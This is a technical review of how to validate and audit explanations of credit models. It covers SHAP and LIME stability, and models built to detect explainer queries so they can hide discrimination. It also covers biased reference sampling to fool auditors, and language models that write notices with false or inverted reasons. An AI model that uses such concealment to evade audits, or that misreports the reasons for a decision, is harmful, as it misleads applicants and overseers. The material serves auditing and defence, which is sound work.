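|---|---|---|
| Stated income | Rounding of up to 3% | Any ratio of debt to income |
| Card balance | A report from a different day | Utilisation and total debt |
| Recent inquiries | One more or one fewer | Whole numbers only |
| Age of oldest account | One month | The average age of accounts |
| Date of birth | None | Fixed |

A lender can estimate the limits for small changes by requesting the same people's files twice, a week or two apart, and measuring the differences. It should recompute every derived input after each change. Baviskar's method keeps each input within its valid range and leaves fixed fields alone, but does not enforce rules that link several inputs, so it could raise a card balance without raising utilisation.

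Scaling the data before adding noise can also distort the test. Văduva and colleagues rescale the inputs, then add noise in proportion to each rescaled value. If the scaling subtracts the average, as it usually does, almost no noise is added to incomes near the average. With an average income of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $20,000, noise of 3% has a typical size of $60 for an income of $52,000 and $1,800 for an income of $110,000.

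In *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) keep altered records realistic by moving each one slightly towards another real record. They group similar records, pick a typical record from a neighbouring group, and move the numerical inputs about 5% of the way towards it. Categories switch to the neighbour's value with a small probability. For example, an applicant with an income of $30,000 and utilisation of 90%, moved towards one with $34,000 and 80%, becomes an applicant with $30,200 and 89.5%. Because the inputs move together, the new record tends to keep the usual relations between them. The method does not check whether an applicant's record could change that way, so it can supplement the table of limits but not replace it.

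The type of change matters as much as its size. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites work by Pawlicki in which shuffling values between records disturbed SHAP more than adding random noise or inserting the median. Shuffling can give an applicant another applicant's income, so a test that uses it may show instability that no real applicant would encounter.

### Measuring and reporting the change

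Vascotto and colleagues compare explanations by the correlation between their rankings of the inputs, and discard any altered record whose predicted class changes. On HELOC, a dataset on home equity credit lines, 28% of 500 cases had an average correlation below 0.80. They then classified the same cases with three neural networks of different sizes. The networks' predictions differed on 44% of the cases with unstable explanations and 18% of the rest. An unstable explanation can therefore be a sign that the decision is uncertain, and a lender might send such cases to a loan officer.

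The threshold of 0.80 does not suit every dataset. Almost every explanation fell below it on a set of mushroom records that all three networks classified perfectly. A high correlation also does not guarantee a stable notice, because with ten inputs, swapping the first and second reasons lowers the correlation only to 0.988.

Attribution values can also change while the top reasons stay the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped numerical inputs into bins before training, which left the model's accuracy unchanged. Kernel SHAP values moved by up to 59 times the method's own sampling noise, yet the three leading inputs stayed the same and the median rank correlation never fell below 0.979. The reverse happened with the two-card applicant, whose top reason changed although the values barely moved. Although the paper changed the preprocessing rather than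 anyone's data, both cases matter for reporting, because a validator who reported only changes in values or only changes in ranking would miss one of them.

As in the rerun test, the main figure for adverse action notices is the share whose stated reasons change. The validator should report it with the typical change in the score and one measure of the distance between the attributions. The validator can reasonably discard records whose decision changed, but should still report their share.

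An average across altered records can hide how many applicants are affected and how badly. Suppose each applicant has 20 altered copies and 2% of all copies produce a different notice. If each copy independently has a 2% chance of producing a different notice, about a third of applicants will see at least one change. If the changes are instead concentrated in as few applicants as possible, only 2% of applicants are affected, but their notices change on every copy. The report should therefore include the share of applicants with any change and the results for the least stable cases.

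Random noise rarely produces the most damaging combination of changes. In a model with 30 inputs, the validator can search for it by setting each input to its upper and lower limits (60 trials), then setting every pair of inputs to each combination of their limits (1,740 trials). This gives a better estimate of the worst case than random copies do. A refused applicant gains little by changing the reasons given for the refusal if she is still refused, so ordinary variation is probably the more important test for a lender. Deliberate changes matter more in fraud detection.

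### Smoothing and its effect on faithfulness

For the two-card applicant, SmoothGrad with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 changes the March gradient from (1, 0) to about (0.53, 0.47). In April the two values swap, so each changes by 0.06 between the months, compared with 1 without smoothing.

Whether smoothing makes the explanation less faithful depends on how much the input changes. If either card's utilisation moves by half a percentage point, the plain gradient predicts the new score exactly, while the smoothed gradient is off by about half of the change in the score. If utilisation moves by ten points up or down, the plain gradient's average squared error is twice that of the smoothed one.

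Too much smoothing is harmful. If the applicant uses 100% of one card and 20% of the other, smoothing with noise of 0.1 correctly gives the second card no weight. Noise of 1 gives it a weight of 0.29, although paying it off would not improve her score. A validator should choose the width of the noise by measuring faithfulness for changes of the size that matter to applicants, such as resetting a factor to its reference value. Shapley values already reflect changes that large, so smoothing is less useful for them.

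A lender can smooth the model instead. Dombrowski and colleagues replace the sharp bends in a neural network with gradual ones and penalise curvature during training. For the two-card model, a gradual version is

$$f_\beta(x_1, x_2) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(e^{\beta x_1} + e^{\beta x_2}\right),$$

where a smaller $\beta$ gives a gentler bend. With $\beta = 10$, the March gradient is (0.525, 0.475) and the score is 1.064 instead of 1.00. If the lender makes its decisions with the smoothed model, the gradient describes those decisions faithfully. If it smooths only a copy for the purpose of explanation, applicants receive reasons from a model that did not score them.

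Neither kind of smoothing stops the top reason from switching, because the March and April records are mirror images and any method that treats the two cards alike has to give mirror-image answers. The lender would do better to treat the two factors as tied, and name both, whenever their contributions differ by less than ordinary variation in the inputs could produce. The difference between the two Shapley values changes by 0.02 from March to April, so a margin of 0.02 would put both cards on both notices. Some applicants will still fall on opposite sides of the margin, but their notices will differ only in whether they mention the second factor.

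### Averaging several explanation methods

Baniecki and Biecek describe a defence by Rieger and Hansen that averages the explanations from several methods. An attack on one method may leave the other explanations unchanged, so the average stays close to its original value. The defence is weaker against an attacker who targets the average directly.

Ordinary variation affects all the methods at once, so averaging them helps less. Vascotto and colleagues combined three attribution methods for neural networks and found the combination about as stable as its components on average, and no more stable than the best of them. They value it as a cautious summary that shows where the methods disagree.

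Averaging explanations can also hide a relevant input. Vascotto and colleagues point out that if two methods give an input a contribution of $v$ and a third gives it $-2v$, the average is zero, although the input is relevant according to all three. Their way of combining methods avoids this by ranking inputs by the absolute size of their contributions and penalising disagreement about the sign. A lender would have to restore the signs before using that ranking for a notice, because otherwise the notice might list a factor that had helped the applicant.

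### Training for stable explanations

Adversarial training means attacking a model while it learns and teaching it to give the right answer anyway. An explanation-aware version also penalises changes in the explanation. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, tested whether the extra penalty is worthwhile. In the simplest version, the training loss for an attacked image $\tilde{x}$ is

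$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}), y\big) + \lambda\, d\big(h_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, h_{\theta'}(x)\big).$$

The first term penalises a wrong prediction, and the second penalises the distance between the new model's explanation of the attacked image and the original model's explanation of the clean one.

Hahnemann and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny photographs, then attacked them by trying to force their explanations into the shape of a square. When the attack had to leave the prediction unchanged, all three ordinary methods of adversarial training reduced its success rate to zero. Most of the explanation-aware methods, which are designed to protect explanations, failed. They also took up to six times as long to train. The researchers do not know why ordinary adversarial training works so well. Curvature is a plausible cause, since a model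 whose output resists small changes to the input may also have gradients that change direction more slowly.

Every defence reduced accuracy on clean images, by 5 to 22 percentage points. The three ordinary methods lowered it from about 92% to between 75% and 80%. Few lenders would accept such a loss to make explanations more stable, and any that would should consider an interpretable model first. The loss may be smaller on credit data. In Baviskar's study, adversarial training raised the network's AUC on clean data from 0.735 to 0.743. However, it also raised the AUC under attack by only 0.008, and Baviskar gives no figures for its effect on SHAP values.

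Hahnemann and colleagues also point out that earlier work on these defences largely overlooked the problem of constant explanations, and that one existing training method could reach its optimum by producing them. They therefore measure how much retraining changes a model's explanations of clean images. They call this fidelity, but it is not faithfulness in the sense used here, because a retrained model may work differently and so require different explanations. Their results cover one explanation method, Grad-CAM, on one kind of network. This kind of training relies on gradients, so it does not work for the tree ensembles that many lenders use.

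### Certified bounds

The defences above rest on tests, and a stronger attack might defeat them. A certificate is a proof that no change within stated limits can have a particular effect. The curvature account leads to a simple one. If the curvature is at most $K$ near a case, then a change of size $r$ can alter the difference between two gradient entries by at most $\sqrt{2}\,K r$. The larger entry stays ahead as long as

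$$r < \frac{g_1 - g_2}{\sqrt{2}\,K}.$$

For the smoothed two-card model with $\beta = 10$, $K$ is 5. An applicant who uses 100% and 80% of her limits has gradient entries of 0.88 and 0.12, so her top reason cannot change until her record moves by at least 0.108. The switch actually occurs at 0.141, so this certified distance is safe but somewhat cautious. For the applicant who uses 100% and 99%, the certified distance is only 0.007. The lender can see from this that her reasons are nearly tied, although certification does not make her explanation stable.

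Văduva and colleagues prove a similar bound for their stability score. If the attributions never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, the score cannot fall below a corresponding level. The bound held in all 720 cases they checked. It limits only how much the attributions change on average, so the order of the reasons can still change.

Other certificates cover attacks that leave the prediction unchanged. Baniecki and Biecek describe a method by Wicker and colleagues for proving that no manipulated explanation of a neural network exists within a given set of inputs or model weights. Wicker and colleagues included credit data in their experiments. Such a certificate does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model.

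*EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026) certifies explanations against an attacker who changes the prediction while trying to keep the explanation looking normal. The guarantee applies to models that take a majority vote over many random subsets of the inputs. An input's importance is the share of subsets containing it whose vote matches the final decision, divided by the number of inputs.

Suppose a model has four inputs (income, utilisation, missed payments and length of credit history) and decides by a vote in which each of the six pairs of inputs casts one vote. It refuses an applicant by five votes to one, with only the pair of utilisation and missed payments favouring approval. She then inflates her income enough to switch the votes of the three pairs that include it, and the model approves her by four votes to two.

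| Input | Pairs that voted for approval | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 of 3 | 0.25 |
| Utilisation | 2 of 3 | 0.17 |
| Missed payments | 2 of 3 | 0.17 |
| Length of history | 1 of 3 | 0.08 |

The false income comes first because an altered input can only change the votes of subsets that contain it, so winning the vote tends to raise its importance. Wang and Jia use this to derive the minimum number of altered inputs that must appear among the top reasons, given how many the attacker can change. Because the method estimates the votes from a random sample of subsets, this minimum holds with a chosen level of confidence, which is 99% in their main tests. The guaranteed share of altered inputs falls as the attacker changes more inputs and rises as the explanation lists more reasons.

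In tests on film reviews with planted trigger words, the new method's top five reasons included 89% of the triggers on average, compared with 49% for Shapley values. The comparison favours the new method, though, because the Shapley values explained the underlying model and not the vote. Calculating them for the vote would have taken far more computation.

The guarantee does not apply to the two-card applicant, whose score never changed. It also does not cover a lender's existing credit model unless the lender replaces that model with a vote over random subsets of the inputs. Wang and Jia's main experiments dropped 80% of the words in each text before every vote. At that rate, each vote on a credit file with 30 inputs would use only six, and a lender would need to check that the votes still predicted default well enough to use.

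## Checking that a provider's explanations match the deployed model

A lender that refuses an applicant because of her gender has a motive to tell her that her income was too low, since the true reason would give her grounds to sue. The lender also writes the notice explaining the refusal, so it has the means to mislead her.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts such adversarial settings with cooperative ones. A company that builds a skin cancer detector and the doctors who use it both want to know when it goes wrong, so the company gains by supplying the most informative explanation possible. A bank, by contrast, gains nothing by giving a rejected applicant evidence for a complaint. Interests inside the bank are more mixed, because a validator who finds hidden discrimination early may save the firm a lawsuit.

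Besides avoiding liability, providers may manipulate explanations for profit or because of their own beliefs, as Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou note in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*. They also point out that a provider can mislead people without making a false statement. They compared explanations from several counterfactual methods for one refused applicant in an Australian credit dataset, and found that a lender could make any input appear in the explanation by switching methods.

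### How artificial cases leave room for concealment

LIME and many forms of SHAP query the model with artificial cases, some of which could not exist. For example, mixing a 22-year-old applicant with a 60-year-old reference customer can produce a 22-year-old with a 35-year credit history. No such person will apply, so the model can treat this case differently from real ones without changing any of the lender's decisions. But the explanation depends on the model's outputs for such cases, so a model could discriminate in every real decision while its explanations look harmless.

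Slack, Hilgard and colleagues first demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). They took models that decided solely on race or gender, altered them to hide this, and used standard versions of LIME and SHAP to explain the altered models' decisions on held-out cases. The table shows how often the explanation ranked some other feature first. The last column shows how often the model altered to mislead SHAP made the same decision as the original.

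| Dataset | Sole basis for decisions | LIME: another feature first | SHAP: another feature first | SHAP: same decision as original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The models that misled LIME agreed with the originals on every held-out case. Misleading SHAP was harder. On the German data, the altered model decided differently for one applicant in five, so a lender using it would have lost some of the discrimination it was trying to hide. In another version of the test, SHAP put a different feature first in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of Communities and Crime cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the rule that SHAP values add up to the difference between the score being explained and the average score, which tends to spread credit over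 several features.

Changing the explanation software's settings does not prevent the concealment. It worked equally well when Slack and colleagues varied the width of LIME's neighbourhood or the number of reference profiles for SHAP. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues repeated the COMPAS experiment in *SHLIME* (2025) and got nearly identical results.

These models were more extreme than real credit models, which use dozens of inputs and, in the US, seldom include race. A validator can rule out direct use of race by reading the list of inputs. A stand-in for race, such as a postcode, is harder to spot, and a lender could try to hide the model's reliance on it in the same way. The German percentages are also rough, because the held-out set had only about 100 people.

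### Substitute models and selected reference data

A provider can also keep its model unchanged and base its explanations on a fairer substitute, the form of fairwashing described earlier. Measuring how often the substitute agrees with the real model may not expose this. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found that substitutes can agree closely with an unfair model, even on people whose data the provider did not use to build the substitutes. They can also agree with other unfair models, so a provider might be able to keep the same substitute after updating its model.

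High overall agreement can hide poor agreement in one group. Suppose a substitute agrees with the real model on 95% of applicants, and a protected group makes up 10% of them. If every disagreement falls in that group, the substitute disagrees with the real model on half of the group's members. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* suggests that low agreement in particular subgroups may be a sign of manipulation, so a validator should report agreement for each group separately.

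A provider using SHAP can mislead people by choosing the reference data, even if the model and software are exactly what it says they are. The hypothetical lender's rejected applicant earns $30,000, uses 90% of her credit limit and scores 20. The table compares her with two approved customers who both score 60.

| Reference customer | Score | Points she loses to income | Points she loses to utilisation |
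|---|---|---|---|
| Income 30,000, utilisation 30% | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Income 50,000, utilisation 60% | 60 | 25 | 15 |

A lender that wanted to keep income off the notice would choose the first customer as the reference. An auditor who checked only whether the reference customers' scores looked typical would not detect this, because the scores are the same.

Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues tested this on real data in *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022). In their scenario, an auditor uses SHAP to measure how much of the outcome gap between two groups comes directly from a sensitive feature. The company supplies the samples, and the auditor tests whether the samples' scores match those in the company's full data. Selecting the samples reduced the apparent importance of the sensitive feature by a median of about 90% on COMPAS and a bank marketing dataset, and about 50% on two other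 datasets. The auditor's tests consistently failed to detect the selection. These results concern differences between groups, but the lender's example shows that an individual notice depends on the reference data in the same way.

### Evidence from real use

There seems to be no documented case of a lender, hospital or supplier of court software deliberately falsifying a model's explanations in real use. The closest examples involve data interfaces. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, revised 2026) cites researchers who found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European Parliament elections. It also cites similar inconsistencies in Meta's advertising system. Neither involved explanations, and discrepancies alone do not show an intent to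 deceive.

Companies in other industries have cheated tests in a similar way. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The lack of known cases in lending is only weak evidence of honesty, because a false explanation would look like an ordinary notice to the applicant.

### Testing the model that made the decisions

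The other checks are of little use if the lender gives the validator a different model from the one it deploys. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditor who can query the model only through an interface the provider controls cannot detect such a substitution, however many queries the auditor sends, provided that the substitute's answers pass the fairness test.

The auditor needs a second source of decisions that the provider does not control. For a lender, this could be the approvals and refusals that applicants received. The auditor submits the same applications to the test interface and counts the mismatches. If the two sources should match exactly, even one mismatch needs an explanation, though the cause may be innocent, such as a model update, a corrected credit file or a loan officer who overruled the model.

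The second source can still be useful if it is inexact. Suppose that matching errors make a fraction $q$ of honest answers look inconsistent, and that the provider falsifies a fraction $\gamma$ of its answers. The chance of a mismatch is then

$$\gamma(1-q) + (1-\gamma)q.$$

In an experiment on US census data, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues inferred gender from names with 94.2% accuracy, so the error rate $q$ was 5.8%. An honest provider would then produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, and one that falsified 10% of its answers would produce about 19. With 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, their method detected manipulation 70% of the time, so it is better at supporting an accusation than at clearing a provider. The auditor also has to estimate $q$ from independent sources, because a provider that supplied the estimate could overstate it and pass off false answers as matching errors.

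The auditor then needs to rerun the stated explanation method on the confirmed model and compare the results with the notices that applicants received. If the lender falsified 1% of its notices, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one falsified notice.

The provider should not know which cases the auditor will use. Suppose an audit compares approval rates in two groups of 500 and allows a gap of 5 percentage points. A lender with a gap of 10 points that knew the cases could pass by changing about 25 of its 1,000 answers. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proposes a protocol that prevents a provider from tailoring its answers to the audit set.

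### Comparing the model's answers to real and artificial cases

Once the auditor has the right model, the next question is whether it treats artificial cases differently from real ones. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, developed an anomaly detector for this purpose, called KNN-CAD. The auditor first collects real cases and records the model's decision on each. For any new case, the detector finds the most similar real cases and measures two distances: $d_{\text{same}}$ to those with the same decision and $d_{\text{other}}$ to those with the opposite decision. The score is

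$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}} + d_{\text{other}}}.$$

If an applicant is 0.2 away from similar people with the same decision and 0.6 away from those with the opposite one, the score is 0.75 and the decision looks normal. If the distances are reversed, the score is 0.25 and the decision is surprising. The detector's test statistic is in effect the average score of the real cases minus that of the artificial cases that LIME or SHAP generates, so a high value suggests concealment.

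Carmichael and Scheirer tried it on the same three datasets as Slack and colleagues.

| Dataset | LIME: honest model | LIME: concealing models | SHAP: honest model | SHAP: concealing models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.13 |

With the right threshold, the detector caught every concealing model and raised no false alarms. For SHAP, any threshold from 0.00 to 0.12 worked. For LIME, only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 worked, because the honest COMPAS model scored almost as high as the concealing models on Communities and Crime.

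The researchers could find that narrow range because they knew which models were honest. An auditor would not know this, but could train several honest models on similar data and measure their scores. If those scores vary by more than 0.01, as they probably would, the auditor would have to set a separate LIME threshold for each dataset.

The detector can also improve an explanation by replacing artificial cases that have suspicious outputs with new ones. For one COMPAS model built to conceal the features it used, the rank correlation between LIME's explanations and those features was 0.10. Replacing the suspicious cases raised it to 0.31, the same as for the model without concealment.

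Testing 500 applicants this way would take about half a million queries, because the results kept getting steadier up to about 1,000 artificial cases for each real one. The auditor also needs realistic cases from a source other than the provider. Carmichael and Scheirer tested only one type of concealment, in models that followed simple rules. A complex credit model might respond oddly to a 22-year-old with a 35-year credit history even if nobody intended it to, which could cause a false alarm. A provider that knew about the detector might also be able to evade it.

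*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains a detector on honest and manipulated answers from about 1,050 models. Auditors can also use versions of LIME and SHAP that keep the altered copies of records close to real ones. Carmichael and Scheirer cite several that reduce this kind of concealment.

### Matched tests on real cases

An auditor can avoid artificial cases by comparing real applicants who differ in only one respect. Suppose the auditor pairs 200 men with 200 women who have nearly the same income, utilisation and credit history. The model makes the same decision for both people in 160 pairs, approves only the man in 30 and approves only the woman in 10. If gender made no difference, the 40 split pairs should divide about evenly, and a division at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. After checking for other differences within the pairs,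 the auditor would have reason to doubt notices that attributed all these refusals to income and utilisation.

The same approach can test a stated reason. If the lender refused someone because of high utilisation, similar applicants with lower utilisation should have been approved more often.

Close matches become scarce as the number of inputs grows. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many real cases an auditor needs when the only evidence is a set of decisions and explanations. In its framework, an explanation covers a region around the applicant and predicts the model's decision for everyone in it, so the auditor can test the prediction only if the cases include other people in that region. The number of cases needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share of the population in the smallest region. If that region contains one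 applicant in 1,000, an auditor who wants 30 people in it needs about 30,000 cases.

The regions can be far smaller than that. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a dataset with $d$ inputs in which any reasonably accurate linear explanation for certain cases covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. That is at most one person in 19,683 with 10 inputs and about one in 1.2 billion with 20, so no lender would have enough applicants to check such an explanation.

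They designed this dataset to be difficult, and they consider some explanations auditable when the data are tabular and have few inputs. Their framework also excludes Shapley values, which do not define a region or predict decisions within it. The results therefore do not give a sample size for auditing SHAP-based notices. Matched pairs can still provide evidence about a single input, especially if the auditor groups overlapping measures of debt or delinquency before matching.

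### Letting the auditor draw the reference data

The auditor should draw the reference data, to prevent the kind of selection that Laberge and colleagues demonstrated. The lender supplies a fixed list of record numbers for everyone in the agreed comparison group. The auditor then picks from the list at random, and the lender provides those records in full. The lender could still leave people off the list, so the auditor should check its length against an independent count of applications.

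If privacy rules or a contract allow the lender to choose the sample, the auditor should at least test the inputs as well as the scores. The auditor in Laberge and colleagues' scenario had the scores for the full data but not the inputs. In the example of the two customers who score 60, comparing their incomes would have shown the difference. Random selection is more reliable than any such test, but it does not settle which comparison group the lender should use.

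### Combining LIME and SHAP

Slack and colleagues found that models designed to make LIME's explanations misleading did not do the same to SHAP's, so running both methods is an extra check that takes little effort. Chauhan and colleagues combine them into one explanation, SHLIME, by multiplying each input's LIME value by its SHAP value.

Chauhan and colleagues tested SHLIME on COMPAS against concealing models that varied in how well they distinguished artificial cases from real ones, measured by an F1 score with a maximum of 1. SHLIME's accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually. LIME alone failed abruptly at about the same point, while SHAP began to weaken at about 0.5. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because they did not test SHLIME against a model designed to mislead the combined method.

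Multiplication also fails when either method gives an input a value of zero, because the product is then zero whatever the other value is. In one COMPAS example from Slack and colleagues, concealment changed LIME's value for race from −0.42 to 0.0, so SHLIME would have given race no importance even if SHAP had ranked it first. Two negative values also multiply to a positive one, which would hide the direction of the effect. An auditor would do better to keep the explanations separate and investigate any sensitive input that ranks highly in either. The two methods often disagree about models that have not been manipulated, so disagreement alone is not evidence of manipulation.

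### Detecting selected counterfactuals

A true counterfactual can still mislead the person who receives it. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) describe a lender that tells a rejected woman she would have qualified with a higher income and two more years of work, but not that she would also have qualified if she had been a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so under its own rule it should have given her the explanation that changed only her gender.

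An auditor can catch this only if the lender set its rule in advance. In another example, Hinns and colleagues list five valid counterfactuals for one applicant. The one with the fewest changes alters her gender. If the lender instead measures distance on a common scale, the closest counterfactual leaves her gender unchanged, though only narrowly, at 1.025 against 1.044. Both rules are reasonable, so a lender that chose between them afterwards could defend either answer.

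Hinns and colleagues found that cherry-picking was difficult to detect even for an auditor with full access to the explanation procedure. Ordinary variation between legitimate settings often changed standard quality measures more than cherry-picking did. They therefore recommend standardised, reproducible procedures that limit the provider's choices, instead of relying on detection afterwards.

Lenders have a good reason to leave gender out of advice, because an applicant cannot act on it. But as Goethals and colleagues point out, a search that is not allowed to change sensitive inputs will never reveal discrimination. The auditor should therefore run a second search that can change these inputs, and use it only to test the model.

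### Whether explanations can work between opposed parties

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve their legal purpose in adversarial settings, even with auditing. They assume that a complex model has no single true reason for a decision. The provider can therefore choose among many plausible explanations by changing the method, its settings, the reference data or the model itself. On the German Credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every person. On a diabetes dataset, two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but SHAP could still give different explanations when their predictions matched. An auditor can reject an absurd explanation but has no objective basis for preferring one plausible explanation to another.

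They also argue that auditing makes the explanations redundant. An auditor has to query the model to check that an explanation is related to it at all. But an auditor who can query the model can test it directly for discrimination and ignore the provider's explanations.

This second argument is convincing if the auditor only wants to know whether the model discriminates. But an applicant cannot query the model, and in the US she is entitled to accurate reasons for a denial. Comparing approval rates between groups would not show whether the reasons in her notice were true, so somebody still has to check the explanation.

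Counterfactual explanations can also reduce the number of queries an auditor needs. *XAudit* (2022) shows that, with such an explanation, one query is enough to test whether a linear model is sensitive to a particular input. The explanation gives the smallest change to the inputs that would lead to a different decision. In a linear model, that change involves every input that has any weight, so an input that stays the same has none. This works only if the provider returns the true smallest change, which an auditor who distrusts the provider would have to check with further queries.

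The argument from ambiguity is stronger, but it does not make every explanation equally defensible. If a model uses only gender, changing an applicant's income has no effect on her score, so a notice that gives her income as the reason is false whatever method the lender used, and auditors can detect this kind of falsehood. Ambiguity is a greater problem in models with many overlapping inputs, where the choice of reference group alone can change the leading reason, as it did in Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation. Setting the method and reference data in advance limits the lender's freedom, but the lender could still choose a rule it expects to be favourable.

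Von Luxburg, who also worked on the paper with Bordt, reaches a narrower conclusion with Bhattacharjee. They argue that people who pool their decisions and explanations can never guarantee that a complex model's explanations are trustworthy, but that an independent auditor with more access to the model might be able to. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also cites a proof that fairwashing remains possible even when a model's predictions are public, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations instead of inspecting the model.

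Bordt and colleagues are right that an explanation from a provider with a stake in the outcome is poor evidence that its model is fair. But they go too far when they treat explanations as useless once an auditor can query the model, because applicants still need accurate reasons and the auditor can expose false ones. If nobody independent can test the deployed model, applicants cannot tell true reasons from invented ones, and their alternative of requiring an interpretable model is safer.

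## Testing explanations written by language models

If a language model, a program that generates text, writes a notice, the notice can contain a false reason that nobody intended. Lenders could use language models in three ways, and each needs a different test. In translation, another method computes the attributions and the language model turns them into prose. In outside explanation, the language model is given another system's decision, but not how that system works, and writes an account of the reasons. In self-explanation, the language model both makes the decision and writes the reasons for it.

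| Use | What the text can be faithful to | What the validator compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The attributions in the prompt | The table of attributions |
| Outside explanation | The application, the decision and any rules in the prompt | The deployed system's decisions on altered applications |
| Self-explanation | The language model's own way of deciding | Its own decisions on altered applications |

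A language model can translate attributions into prose accurately and still produce a misleading explanation, because the prose repeats any flaws in the attributions. This happens, for example, when the lender has chosen misleading reference data. US banks also have little official direction on these tests, since the April 2026 model-risk guidance excludes generative AI.

### Checking prose against the attributions

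Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, proposed an automatic check for translations. A second language model reads the prose without seeing the attributions. For every factor the prose mentions, it extracts the value, the direction (for or against the applicant) and the rank. A program then compares these with the table and calculates an accuracy for each:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{extracted items that match the table}}{\text{all extracted items}}.$$

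Suppose the hypothetical lender's table lists three factors for a refused applicant, and a language model drafts this notice: "We could not approve your application because you are using 90% of your credit limit and, with only one open account, have little experience of managing credit."

| Factor | Value | Points | In the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 90% | −24 | First reason |
| Open accounts | 1 | +9 | Second reason |
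| Recent inquiries | 5 | −8 | Missing |

The draft gives both values correctly and lists the two factors in the right order by size, but it gets the direction of the second wrong, because having one account helped this applicant. It scores 100% for value, 100% for rank and 50% for direction, an average of 83%. Yet one of its two reasons is false, and it omits the inquiries that did count against her. If she opens another account to gain experience, she may lose some of the nine points and add a sixth inquiry.

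The formula counts only factors that the prose mentions, so it does not penalise the omission. A validator should therefore not average the scores, but should pass a notice only if it names every reason the lender selected and no others, with the right direction and value for each.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) tested five language models in this way. The models explained 100 refusals from the German credit data, and each prompt included the three factors with the largest SHAP values.

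| Model | Value correct | Direction correct | Rank correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

Newer models may do better than these. With three factors in each text, 98% accuracy means about six wrong directions per 100 refusals, and these could fall in six different notices.

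Across the study's four datasets, 86% of the errors in direction were like the one in the draft, with a favourable factor presented as a reason for the adverse decision. On the German data, three values that sound bad but helped applicants, such as having no checking account, caused 43% of the errors, and GPT-4o-mini never described these three correctly.

GPT-4o-mini identified the leading factor correctly for 90% of men but only 65% of women. It put checking-account status first regardless of its actual rank, which was right more often for men. A validator should therefore report error rates for each group, even when the underlying attributions are equally accurate for both.

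Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had already found signs that models replace surprising attributions with more plausible ones. They reversed the order and signs of the attributions before passing them to four models from 2024. Between 15% and 31% of the directions in the prose matched the original tables, compared with the 4% or so expected if the models had followed the reversed tables. Validators can run the same kind of check by reversing one sign in a test prompt and seeing whether the prose changes with it. If it doesn't, the model is writing from its general knowledge of credit and not from the table.

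The extraction step also makes mistakes. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. In a test by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, the step flagged all 60 narratives written from shuffled attributions, but with 60 cases the true miss rate could still be as high as 5%. Shuffling also probably produces several errors at once, which are easier to catch than a single wrong direction.

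*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system that also sends each mismatch back to the writing model for correction. A lender that uses such a system should validate the final text with a different extractor, because the writing model has already had several chances to correct the text against the first one.

Lenders can prevent many of these errors by selecting the principal reasons before the language model writes the notice, and by leaving favourable factors out of the prompt. They can also use fixed phrases instead of a language model, because Regulation B requires only that a notice name the factors. A language model therefore has to offer a clear benefit to justify the extra checks. If a lender does use one, fixed phrases are a good fallback for drafts that fail those checks. Tiwari's credit prototype keeps the score, SHAP values, policy text and generated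 text separate, which lets a reviewer trace an error to its source.

### Explaining a decision by another system

A language model given only an application and a refusal has to guess the reasons for the refusal. The guess may be right, but the validator has to test it on the system that made the decision.

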